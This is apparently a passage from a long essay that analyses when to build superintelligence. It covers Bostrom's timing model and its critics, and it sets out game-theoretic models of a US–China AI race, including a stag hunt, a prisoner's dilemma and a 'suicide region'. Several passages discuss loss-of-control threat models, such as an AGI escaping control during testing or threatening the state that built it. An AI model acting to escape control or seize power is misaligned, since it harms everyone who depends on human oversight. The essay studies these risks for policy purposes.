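Long delays are best only when the risk starts high and research makes slow but real progress. If progress is fast, the danger is soon gone, and if there is hardly any progress, waiting achieves little. An appendix to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* confirms that the value of life after AGI affects the best timing less than one might expect. Even if that life were infinitely good, it would be better to wait while the chance of success was growing faster than people were dying.

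These delays are probably too short, because Bostrom's death rate is about three times the actual one. He assumes that everyone has the same chance of dying each year, so an average of 40 remaining years implies an annual death rate of one in 40, or 2.5 per cent. But most people alive today are not yet old, and few of them will die soon. In his model about 200 million people die in the first year of delay, compared with 62 million in reality. With his death rate, a year's delay must lower the risk by 1.25 percentage points to be justified if the risk is 50 per cent, and by 0.125 points if it is 95 per cent.

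This makes a large difference at moderate risks. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and research removes a tenth of it each year, Bostrom's best delay is eight months. Under the timing rule, with a death rate of 0.8 per cent, it is best to wait until the risk falls to about 7 per cent, which takes about ten years. The true delay is somewhat shorter, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

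Bostrom adds several complications, most of which change the best delay by a few years. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay without them is 9.4 years. Discounting the future at 3 per cent a year lengthens it to 11.3 years, because the distant centuries that AGI might add count for less. If life after AGI is also twice as good as life now, the delay falls to 6.7 years. If extra years are also worth less to people who already have many, it rises to 8.4 years, and the risk at launch would still be about 21 per cent.

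### Pausing after AGI exists

The most important complication is that safety research may go faster at some times than at others. In what Bostrom calls Phase 1, nobody can build AGI yet, so researchers have only weaker systems to study and progress is moderate. In Phase 2, AGI exists but its developers delay deploying it. They can test the real system and use it to help with research, which Bostrom expects to bring a "safety windfall". In his main scenarios, research removes risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, then 25 per cent for a year, 5 or 10 per cent for five years, and 2 per cent after that.

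The next table gives the best pause if AGI were available today and the five-year stage ran at 5 per cent. The risks at launch follow from Bostrom's rates.

| Risk when AGI becomes available | Best pause | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 1% |
| 5% | 3.6 months | 3.5% |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 26% |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 32% |
| 95% | 6.3 years | 38% |

The pauses tend to end exactly when a stage of faster progress does, while the danger is still very high by most people's standards. On these assumptions, someone who started with a one-in-two chance of killing everyone would launch when the chance was still one in four.

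Bostrom often favors reaching AGI sooner, because the fastest progress comes after it exists. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose AGI is five years away, and research removes 5 per cent of the risk each year until then. If the risk today is 50 per cent or less, he would build AGI at once if he could, and then pause for up to 1.3 years. At 80 per cent or more, he would not hurry. But if AGI is twenty years away, he would hurry even at 99 per cent, because so many people would die during the wait.

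Using safety tests to decide when to launch would be better than pausing for a fixed time. Bostrom considers developers who know only that the risk is one of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent, and who run an imperfect test each time research removes another fifth of the risk. They launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it fails. In the scenario with AGI five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent. This works only if the developers are willing to delay the launch when a test fails.

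People would also disagree about the best date. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and may not live to see a later launch, so Bostrom thinks giving extra weight to the worst off favors speed. Someone who thinks a life is complete at about seventy would favor a longer delay, because the young would have the most to lose from a failed launch. Bostrom replies that people tire of old age because of illness and loneliness, which AGI might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

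### What Bostrom's critics object to

Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. In the comments, the researcher Jan Kulveit objected that living people want more than long and pleasant lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that caring about family can be a reason to build sooner as well as to wait, because people also love their aging parents. He left the wish for the world not to end to a separate study, which is a serious omission from a paper about how large a risk of ending the world to accept.

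Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was harsher, comparing counting only living people with the outlook of someone who would kill others to avoid dying, which he called "deeply sociopathic". The same reasoning, he said, would have led earlier generations to risk everything for a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that governments do put their living citizens first, spending far more on them than on nuclear waste or climate change. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist.

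Habryka is right about that difference, and even a little concern for future people changes the results considerably. One reader reran Bostrom's model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay rises from eight months to 11 years. People could still expect to live for about 1,000 more years, and the risk at launch would be about 6 per cent instead of 19. Under the reader's assumption, every delay in Bostrom's basic model grew by at least four years. This result doesn't require giving the risk of extinction the extraordinary moral weight that *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* opposes.

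In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions collective consent. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom had told Kulveit that a patient makes the final decision about surgery, but that an analysis of the odds can still help. This is a reasonable defense of doing the calculation, but the comparison is misleading. A surgeon operates on one patient who has agreed to it, whereas launching a superintelligence would expose both an 80-year-old who wanted it and a 10-year-old who didn't to the risk.

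Another reader pointed out that, by the simplest model's standard, it would also be worth killing nearly 97 per cent of people to give the rest 1,400 years each. Bostrom replied that he meant the model only to calculate when life expectancy rises, not to show that such a risk is acceptable. He also does not think the paper as a whole supports any particular policy. Häggström finds this evasive because Bostrom chose which perspective to publish first and policymakers may take the results literally.

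Several readers questioned how much most people would gain from AGI. Life-extending treatments might go only to the rich, in which case most people would take the risk for nothing. Powerful people might use an obedient AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which would be worse than death for many. Medicine might also extend life without AGI. Bostrom models that possibility and agrees that it would justify longer delays, but one reader complained that he never estimates how likely it is. Bostrom answered that progress against aging has been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

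### Whether waiting lowers the risk

All these calculations assume that the risk falls while people wait. Nobody has measured how quickly safety research lowers the risk of extinction, and Bostrom's rates are illustrative. He also lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm.

An early pause may not help much, because researchers may need advanced systems to study. Methods that control today's models may fail on an AGI built differently, and nobody can test them on a system that doesn't exist. If so, a year of delay is more useful after AGI exists than before. But the timing rule requires little progress when the risk is high. If the risk of extinction is 50 per cent, research that removed only 5 per cent of that risk a year would lower it by 2.5 percentage points in the first year, about six times what the rule requires.

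By the same arithmetic, Bostrom's late pause may be too short. In his scenario with even odds, the risk is 26 per cent after 1.3 years, and research then removes 5 per cent of that risk a year, or 1.3 percentage points. At that level of risk and the actual death rate, a year's delay needs to remove only 0.6 points to be worthwhile. Someone who counts only living people but is not impatient should therefore keep waiting.

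A late pause is also harder to carry out, because the developers would have to hold back a finished AGI while competitors caught up. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using up its lead on precautions, since such a pause ends by itself, but he puts current leads at a few months, which is shorter than most of the pauses he recommends at even odds. His model also assumes that an AGI can't cause a catastrophe before its launch, but one that could escape human control might cause a catastrophe during testing.

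Hardware is a stronger reason to think that waiting could raise the risk. If governments stop the training of new models but chips and algorithms keep improving, developers could jump to far more powerful systems as soon as the pause ended, and society would have had no practice with the systems in between. In an extreme case, the pause would last until people could run a superintelligence on a home computer, when no government could control it. One of Bostrom's critics replied that a proper pause would stop progress in chips and algorithms too, and Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban to cover both. Such a ban would prevent the sudden jump, but it would require governments to control much more of the economy, and Bostrom fears that strong enough enforcement could become totalitarian. The critic pointed out that states already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without a global dictatorship.

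Other dangers continue during a pause, including pandemics, nuclear war and the misuse of existing AI. For living people, these add little to the harm of waiting. If they carried a 0.2 per cent chance of killing everyone each year, the fall in AI risk needed to justify waiting at even odds of extinction would rise from 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points. They matter more to someone who counts future generations, because for her they are nearly all of the harm of delay. AI just short of AGI could increase these dangers, for example by spreading biological weapons. When Bostrom doubles the death rate during the pause, the best pause at an 80 per cent risk falls from 6.3 to 2.6 years. If medicine instead made everyone as safe as a healthy 20-year-old before the launch, the best pause would rise to 18 years.

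Finally, a pause might never end. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of this, and that people care only about reaching a world with safe AGI. If the risk of extinction from AGI is 50 per cent, the pause would have to lower it by about 5.6 percentage points to make up for the chance of a permanent ban. If the risk is 95 per cent, a reduction of about 0.6 points would be enough. If it is 10 per cent, even removing it completely would only break even. The danger of a permanent ban is therefore a good reason to oppose a pause for people who think the risk is low, but a weak one for those who think it is high. It is weaker still for anyone who values a world without AGI, since a permanent ban would preserve that world.

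Bostrom describes how a pause could become permanent without anyone intending it. Each time the launch date arrives, officials could decide to wait a little longer. If the people in charge are usually neither very old nor very sick, each new group would have its own reasons to prefer a delay of another few decades. He thinks competition would normally prevent this, so the danger is greatest when one country or an international body controls the date. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no end date, although Bostrom reads them as wanting humanity to build superintelligence eventually.

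## When two rival states would both gain by refraining

So far the government has had no rival. Now suppose that two states could each build AGI, that neither has started, and that each must choose without knowing what the other will do. If the risk of extinction is low, each will build AGI even though both would be better off if neither did. People who want their own country to press on often describe the situation as this kind of trap. They are wrong if the risk is high enough, because a state that knew its rival was refraining would then have no reason to build.

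### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. If an agreement between two states is a Nash equilibrium, each state has a reason to keep it as long as it expects the other to. If the agreement isn't an equilibrium, at least one state would gain by cheating, so the agreement needs penalties.

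The table shows how one state ranks the four possible outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), in each of two well-known games. The rival ranks them the same way from its own side.

| This state | Its rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrains | Refrains | 3 | 4 |
| Builds | Refrains | 4 | 3 |
| Builds | Builds | 2 | 2 |
| Refrains | Builds | 1 | 1 |

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both keep silent than if they both betray. With AGI, a state in this game does better by building if its rival refrains (a payoff of 4 instead of 3) and also if its rival builds (2 instead of 1). Because building is better in either case, it is called the dominant choice. Both states therefore build and get 2 each, although they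 would each have got 3 if both had refrained.

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. A state in this game prefers to refrain if its rival refrains and to build if its rival builds, so both refraining and both building are equilibria. Both states prefer the first, but a state that refrains while its rival builds gets its worst outcome. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) points out that acting alone, which here means building, can therefore be the less risky choice for players who don't trust each other.

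The two games differ only in which outcomes each state ranks first and second. To find out which game two states are in, we can ask whether either would want to build AGI if it knew that the other never would. A government without a rival faces the same question, so the break-even risk should help to answer it.

### The risk at which mutual restraint becomes stable

A philosophy teacher does this calculation for superintelligence in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a LessWrong post of August 2026. If neither state builds, both get 0. If one state builds first and keeps control of its AI, it gets W, the value of winning. Its rival gets a negative payoff, because the winner uses the AI to take things from the rival. The winner loses control with probability p, in which case both states suffer a doom loss D. Only the first superintelligence affects the payoffs, since it could defeat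 or prevent any later one. If both states build, they are equally likely to win.

A state that builds while its rival refrains has an expected payoff of

(1 − p) × W − p × D

If it refrains too, it gets 0. It therefore has no reason to break a mutual restraint once the payoff from building is negative, which happens when

p > W / (W + D)

This is the break-even formula again, with the value of winning as the benefit and doom as the loss. With the earlier values of 10 and 90, the threshold is 10 per cent. The next table gives the payoffs at one risk below the threshold and one above it, assuming, as the post does, that losing is as bad as winning is good.

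| This state | Its rival | Payoff at a 5% risk | Payoff at a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrains | Refrains | 0 | 0 |
| Builds | Refrains | 5 | −10 |
| Builds | Builds | −4.5 | −18 |
| Refrains | Builds | −14 | −26 |

At 5 per cent the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would still prefer an agreement to a race, but either would gain 5 points by breaking it, so the agreement would need a penalty of more than 5 points. At 20 per cent they are in a stag hunt, and a state that broke the agreement would lose 10 points even if nobody punished it.

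The formula doesn't include the loser's payoff, because a state deciding whether to break mutual restraint compares building alone with nobody building, and its rival doesn't win in either case. So even if a government dreads living under a foreign superintelligence, that fear gives it no reason to build first. This assumes that nobody ever builds if both refrain.

### Whether an agreement needs a risk above 50 per cent

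The post partly replies to Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety arguments, who claims that nuclear deterrence is no precedent for stopping AI. A state can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but people who fear AGI see building it as equivalent to using it. If a rival built a controllable AGI in secret, the other state could not retaliate. Ash concludes that deterrence can't work unless a government's p(doom) is "well north of 50%".

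The formula gives a threshold of 50 per cent only if doom is as bad as winning is good, and 10 per cent if doom is nine times as bad. The post adds that Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more, so an agreement with China could be stable by their own estimates.

One reader of the post objected that the benefit of winning might exceed the harm of doom, since the winner could use the resources of the whole reachable universe. If the benefit were twice the harm, the threshold would be 67 per cent. The reader doubted that real leaders think on that scale, but added that an individual leader might also escape death from old age. The author replied that government officials are not yet taking longer lives into account, though the heads of AI companies might be.

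Ash's point about secrecy is stronger, but it concerns trust rather than the threshold. At a 20 per cent risk, a state that refrains instead of building gains 10 points if its rival also refrains (0 instead of −10) and loses 8 if its rival builds (−26 instead of −18). It should therefore refrain if it thinks its rival is more than 44 per cent likely to refrain (8 in 18). The same calculation gives the confidence needed at other levels of risk. In the last column, living under a rival's superintelligence is as bad as extinction.

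| Risk of doom | Confidence needed if losing costs 10 | Confidence needed if losing costs 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 81% | 96% |
| 20% | 44% | 80% |
| 50% | 11% | 38% |

Fear of losing still matters, because it makes a state less willing to rely on a rival that might cheat, even though it gives the state no reason to cheat itself. A government that feared foreign domination as much as extinction, and thought its rival had an even chance of cheating, should refrain only if the risk of extinction were above 40 per cent. Ash's figure is somewhat too high for that government, and much too high for one that trusted its rival more or feared domination less.

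### Agreeing to go slower

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, model a different choice. Each of two countries develops AGI either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace that takes resources away from reducing risk. Their model uses four quantities:

- A is the payoff to the country that develops AGI first.
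- B is the smaller payoff to the other country, which can still use AGI once it exists.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace comes first when its rival accelerates. It is below 0.5, while two countries at the same pace have an even chance.
- c is the cost to each country if either of them accelerates. It covers loss of control, misuse and war between great powers.

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. Coming first instead of second is worth A − B, so accelerating gains it (0.5 − x)(A − B) and costs it c. If

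(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

accelerating is the dominant choice and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose that A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3. A country that accelerates alone then gains 0.2 × 60, or 12 points, before subtracting c. If c is 5, both countries accelerate and get 65 each, although they would have had 70 each at the baseline pace. If c is 20, a country that accelerates alone gets 62 instead of 70, so both keeping to the baseline pace is a second equilibrium. Both accelerating is still an equilibrium too, because a country whose rival accelerates loses c either way and improves its chance of coming first by accelerating as well.

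In this model, one of the two countries always develops AGI. "Cooperation" therefore means developing it more slowly and carefully, and neither country has the option of not building it. The condition can help to judge the kind of slowdown Amodei wants, but not the kind of ban Sanders wants. It can even mislead someone who, like Yudkowsky, expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone whether it is developed quickly or slowly. On his view, acceleration adds almost nothing to the danger, so c would be close to zero and the model would predict a race, even though the same view gives both countries an overwhelming reason not to build at all.

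Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that repeatedly choose whether to accelerate until one of them develops AGI, earning returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. Each country can promise to keep to the baseline pace until the other accelerates, and then to accelerate permanently. This threat can sustain an agreement even if the countries would face a prisoner's dilemma when choosing only once, but only while AGI seems far enough away.

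To see why, suppose that c is 5 in the example and that each year without AGI is worth 3 to each country if both go slowly, 2 if both accelerate, and 4 to a country that accelerates alone. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, keeping the agreement is worth 97 and breaking it is worth 86. At 50 per cent, the values are 73 and 74, because there may be no later years in which to punish the country that broke it. Two countries that want to rely on this threat should therefore agree early, while the yearly chance of AGI is still low.

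A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), reaches a bleaker result. It models the United States and China as facing a single choice in a prisoner's dilemma. In the model, mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other.

### A pause that ends with someone winning

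*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose either to race to superintelligence or to pause for a time to make the AI as safe as possible. If both pause, one of them still eventually wins the race, and does so safely, so the model is about building superintelligence later rather than never building it.

A safe win is worth 1. Losing to a rival that keeps control of its AI is worth 1 − W, where W now stands for the winner's advantage on a scale from 0 to 1. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing. If there is a catastrophe, each state loses C. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses and wins has none. The parameter σ measures uncertainty about how to reach superintelligence. When σ is small, even a slight lead nearly decides the race.

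Take two equally capable states, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. If one of them races instead, it gives up 0.15 of safety for speed, and its chance of winning rises to

1 / (1 + e^(−0.15 / 0.1)) ≈ 82%

Its expected payoff is then

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C)

This is below 0.5 if C is above about 1.6, so a mutual pause is stable if a catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.

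A state whose rival is racing faces a harder choice. If it pauses, it has only an 18 per cent chance of winning, and the chance of catastrophe is about 12 per cent. If it races too, its chance of winning rises to 50 per cent and the chance of catastrophe to 15 per cent. Pausing is the better choice only if C is above about 8.9, in which case each state does best by pausing whatever the other does.

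Roussel and colleagues divide the possibilities into four "worlds". These two equal states are in Preemption, where both race, when C is below 1.6. They are in Trust, which is a stag hunt, when C is between 1.6 and 8.9. They are in Safe Harmony, where both pause, when C is above 8.9.

The fourth world, Subversion, requires unequal rivals. Suppose one state has a lead large enough to win 88 per cent of the time when both make the same choice, and C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway. The other state races because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. It therefore takes a greater fear of catastrophe to make the trailing state pause than to make the leader pause.

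Safe Harmony has no counterpart in the LessWrong model unless doom is certain. In that model, the risk is the same whoever builds AGI, so a state can't reduce it by refraining while its rival builds. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses might still win, and if it does, there is no catastrophe.

The models also differ in their treatment of losing. With W at 1, a safe loss is worth 0, so C measures how much worse a catastrophe would be than domination by the rival. A government that thinks them equally bad has a C of zero and will race. In the LessWrong model, the same government could keep to mutual restraint at a risk of 15 per cent, because neither state would ever build AGI and so its rival would not dominate it. A temporary pause leaves it with an even chance of losing to its rival later. States that fear each other more than they fear AI might therefore find a permanent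 ban easier to keep than a pause.

The thresholds also depend heavily on the other assumptions. The next table applies the formulas of Roussel and colleagues to equal rivals and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | C above which a mutual pause is stable | C above which pausing is best whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1, racing risk of 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The loser keeps some of the benefit (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
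| The path is more uncertain (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Racing risk of 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Racing risk of 50% | 0 | 73 |

Sharing the benefits of superintelligence with the loser makes a pause easier to keep. Uncertainty also helps, because it makes cutting corners less likely to decide who wins.

In the last row, racing is more dangerous, yet the catastrophe has to be far worse before pausing is best whatever the rival does. This is because a state in this model can gain speed only by giving up safety, so one that races at a 50 per cent risk is also extremely fast, and a rival that pauses has less than a 1 per cent chance of winning. In reality, a reckless project might not be much faster than a careful one. The 15 per cent figure is also rough, since Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of researchers, including the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

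Nobody knows what value of C governments have in mind. Roussel and colleagues argue that it is rising, citing the 2023 open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley Park summit and the new government AI safety institutes. These are signs of growing concern, but they don't show how governments weigh a catastrophe against a win, and most come from the United States and its allies. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from Roussel's own research group, Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, accepts that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think racing is worth the danger.

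### The Manhattan Trap

Each of these models takes the value of winning as given. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that advocates of racing have overestimated it. The usual argument for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and infer three dangers from them.

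A race to build superintelligence could start a war. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, China and the United States would each have reason to attack the other's data centers before the other finished building it. A state might also lose control of its own AI. Gradual improvement would give rivals time to catch up, so a decisive advantage requires very rapid progress, which leaves little time to develop methods of control. An AI that could defeat every foreign army would also threaten the state that built it. Finally, the few people in charge of a controlled superintelligence would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, so American democracy could end even if the United States won the race.

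A state must get past all three dangers to win anything worth having. If it had an 80 per cent chance of getting past each, it would have only a 51 per cent chance of getting past them all.

The argument about control is the strongest because it follows almost directly from the claim that superintelligence would be a decisive weapon. The argument about democracy should persuade citizens but may not persuade their rulers. A president or party leadership that expected to control the AI might count extra power at home as a benefit. Treating a state as a single player hides this conflict, and Roussel and colleagues list domestic politics among the things their model leaves out.

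Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their illustration, a state gets a payoff of 10 if both refrain, 2 if it builds alone, 1 if both build and 0 if it refrains alone. (Their printed table gives the other state's payoff first in each pair.) With these payoffs, a state should refrain if it is more than about 11 per cent sure that its rival will too. They use this to argue that monitoring of an agreement could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

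The 11 per cent threshold is so low mainly because refraining alone is only 1 point worse than a race. Someone who thinks domination by a rival would be a disaster would give refraining alone a payoff much lower than 0. If that payoff were −20, the state would need to be 72 per cent sure that its rival would refrain.

They also give an example in which a state builds despite the danger. The United States could build superintelligence with a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it refrains, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which would end either in loss of control or in a decisive advantage for China. The United States regards these outcomes as equally bad, so it takes the lower risk and builds. But it would refrain if an agreement brought the chance that China builds below 10 per cent, even if it didn't trust China completely or value humanity above itself.

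### What each side has to believe about the other

In all of these models, both states assess the danger the same way, and each knows that the other does. Abraham and colleagues state this assumption explicitly but say that governments may judge the same evidence differently.

A difference in beliefs alone can prevent an agreement. Under the LessWrong payoffs, suppose the United States puts the risk at 20 per cent and China puts it at 5 per cent. The United States would keep an agreement if China did. But China thinks it would gain 5 points by building alone, so it builds regardless of what the United States does. If the United States knows this, it builds as well.

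The same thing can happen when both governments are equally afraid. If both put the risk at 20 per cent, but the United States wrongly believes that China puts it at 5 per cent, the United States will expect China to cheat and build first itself. Correcting that mistake might not be enough, because China might not know that the United States had corrected it and so might expect the United States to build. This is why Abraham and colleagues say that cooperation requires common knowledge, which means that both sides know something, both know that the other knows it, and so on.

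A leader's private fear of AI therefore doesn't help much to secure mutual restraint. An American president who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but tells the public that AI is almost entirely good, gives the rival government no reason to expect American restraint. Public statements can change what a rival expects, but a government that intended to cheat could make them too, so each state would also need some way to check what the other is doing.

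Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the LessWrong post quotes, thinks that greater awareness of AGI would make an agreement less stable. A government that understood AGI well enough to fear it would also understand that a lag of a few months could become permanent. He is right that awareness can raise the value of winning as well as the perceived danger. If W rises from 10 to 90 while D stays at 90, the threshold goes up from 10 to 50 per cent. Katzke and Futerman answer that a government that fully understood superintelligence would also see how little it stood to gain from winning. Learning more about AGI could therefore move two states toward an agreement or away from one, depending on how much they came to think they would gain from winning.

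The behavior of AI developers doesn't show which game they are in, because people can race by mistake. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, grants that developers say they are racing and are plainly going fast, but argues that going fast isn't clearly in their selfish interest.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing" toward superintelligence, and they urge the United States not to provoke a race. One reader of *The Selfish Moratorium* called the race mostly an American idea and said that Chinese policy documents focus more on spreading cheap models through industry. Xi Jinping has also mentioned the danger of losing control of AI in a speech. None of this shows how probable the Chinese leadership would consider extinction. Rendall and colleagues also think that policymakers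 without direct experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, in which case they would ignore both its potential benefits and its danger.

If China is not racing now, the United States has a chance to reach an agreement before either state expects the other to cheat. It could lose that chance by appearing to race, because a state in a stag hunt does best to build if its rival builds. Once each state expects the other to build, even the prospect of a much greater disaster might not change a government's mind. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of the disaster does not affect the decision, because waiting does nothing to prevent it.

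## Whether to refrain while a rival builds

A government that refrains can't remove the risk from other people's projects. Suppose that building AGI carries a 50 per cent risk of extinction, and that if the government refrains, there is still an 80 per cent chance that a rival builds an equally dangerous system. The risk that remains is

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

Restraint therefore lowers the risk by 10 percentage points. It would have lowered it by 50 if nobody else could build AGI.

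The chance that someone else builds AGI can be high even without one determined rival. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries. Most were probably too small to succeed, but if five contenders each had an independent 30 per cent chance of building AGI, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 83 per cent.

Refraining can be worthwhile even if it lowers the chance of extinction by only ten percentage points. Suppose again that winning is worth 10, losing to a rival −10 and extinction −90, and that two states that both build are equally likely to win. Suppose also that the outcome is worth 0 if neither builds, and that the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if either or both do. If the rival has an 80 per cent chance of building, refraining is worth −40 and building −44, so the government should refrain. If the rival is certain to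 build, refraining is worth −50 and building −45, so the government should build. On these figures, the government should refrain unless the chance that the rival builds is above about 89 per cent.

### The suicide region

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (revised May 2026), finance researcher David Tan studies the case where a rival is building AGI. He concludes that once a race is under way, no disaster is large enough to deter either side from finishing it.

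In his model, two players are racing to deploy AGI. The one that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. There are five quantities:

- V is the value of AGI if it works as intended.
- I is the cost of the leader's investment.
- p is the probability that the AGI is misaligned and causes a catastrophe.
- D is the loss that each player suffers in a catastrophe.
- S is the follower's share of V, which Tan expects to be close to zero.

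The leader's expected payoff is

(1 − p) × (1 − S) × V − p × D − I

and the follower's is

(1 − p) × S × V − p × D

A catastrophe would hurt both players equally, so the expected loss, p × D, appears in both payoffs. It cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better when

V > I / ((1 − p) × (1 − 2S))

Tan calls this value the preemption threshold. A player above it would rather lead than follow, but it might still expect to lose by leading. To expect a gain, it needs

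V > (I + p × D) / ((1 − p) × (1 − S))

which he calls the survival threshold. Between the two thresholds is the "suicide region", where each player deploys to avoid coming second, although deploying has a negative expected value.

The next table gives both thresholds for an investment of 1, a catastrophe that costs each player 20, and no share for the follower.

| Risk of catastrophe | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold |
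|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 22 |
| 95% | 20 | 400 |

If AGI is worth 10 and the risk is 50 per cent, the leader expects −6 and the follower −10. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, they would expect −96 and −100. Leading is better by 4 points in both cases. A worse catastrophe raises only the survival threshold, so the suicide region grows.

The size of the loss cancels out, but its probability still affects the decision. When catastrophe is more likely, the leader is less likely to collect the prize, so the prize has to be larger to justify the investment. A player who expected AGI to be worth 10 times the investment would deploy only if the risk were below 90 per cent. Risk is a weak deterrent if the prize is enormous. If AGI were worth 1,000 times the investment, the risk would have to be above 99.9 per cent to stop the race.

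Tan expects "warning shots", limited AI disasters that might frighten governments into cooperating, to fail because they would raise the players' estimate of D, the size of the harm, which has no effect on the preemption threshold. But a disaster could also raise their estimate of p, the probability of misalignment, and this would raise the threshold. If the prize were very large, their estimate of p would have to rise close to certainty before it changed what they did.

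Tan contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a larger catastrophe does deter a first strike. A state that holds its fire survives, so waiting is worth about zero instead of −p × D. With the same numbers and even odds of success, a first strike would have to be worth 22 before a state launched it. However, he assumes that the nuclear rival holds its fire if the other state does, whereas the AGI rival deploys even if the other state waits. If the AGI rival held back too, waiting would be worth zero and the threshold for deploying AGI would also be 22.

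Tan's payoffs therefore describe a stag hunt. When AGI is worth 10, a player gets 0 if neither deploys, −6 if it deploys alone and −10 if only its rival deploys. Two players who each expected the other to hold back would have no reason to deploy. Tan thinks voluntary agreements to pause are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs, but an agreement could work by changing what each player expects of the other. His argument is much stronger when a player is convinced its rival is about to deploy.

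### Builders who think they are safer

So far both players' systems have been equally dangerous. Tan also considers a player who believes that its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. Following then has an extra disadvantage, because the more dangerous system would be the one that gets deployed. He calls the extra reason to lead the "saviour premium", and it equals

D × (rival's risk − own risk)

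The size of the catastrophe now matters again, but a larger one makes the player more willing to deploy. With D at 20 and an investment of 1, a player who puts its own risk at 50 per cent and its rival's at 55 per cent has a premium of 1, which covers the investment. It would therefore deploy for any prize. If D were 200, a difference of half a percentage point between the two risks would be enough.

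This helps explain why some people who think AGI is very dangerous are building it. They don't think they can bring about a world in which nobody builds AGI, so they don't compare their own project with that world. Tan gives three examples. Dario Amodei has argued that Anthropic has to work at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards. Elon Musk presented xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google. Sam Altman has described AGI under American leadership as the only hedge against authoritarian alternatives. Tan attributes all three positions to a belief that they are safer than their rivals. That explanation fits Amodei and Musk better than Altman, whose reason is mostly about who would hold power.

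If a company or government refrains from building AGI, the remaining risk is the chance that a rival builds it, multiplied by the risk from the rival's AGI. In the example at the start of this section, that is 40 per cent. Building first would therefore reduce the danger only if the builder's own AGI carried a risk below 40 per cent. Being slightly safer than the rival's 50 per cent would not be enough, because there was a one-in-five chance that the rival would never have built AGI. If the chance of the rival building were only 30 per cent, the builder's own risk would have to be below 15 per cent.

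Two rivals can also each believe they are the safer one, and at least one must be wrong. Rendall and colleagues connect this kind of disagreement with the "unilateralist's curse". When several people can each take a dangerous step alone, the one who takes it tends to be the one who most underestimates the danger. A builder that is more confident than its competitors should therefore consider whether it has made a mistake. Its leaders will find that hard when their plans and fortunes depend on being right.

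### Making the winner pay or share

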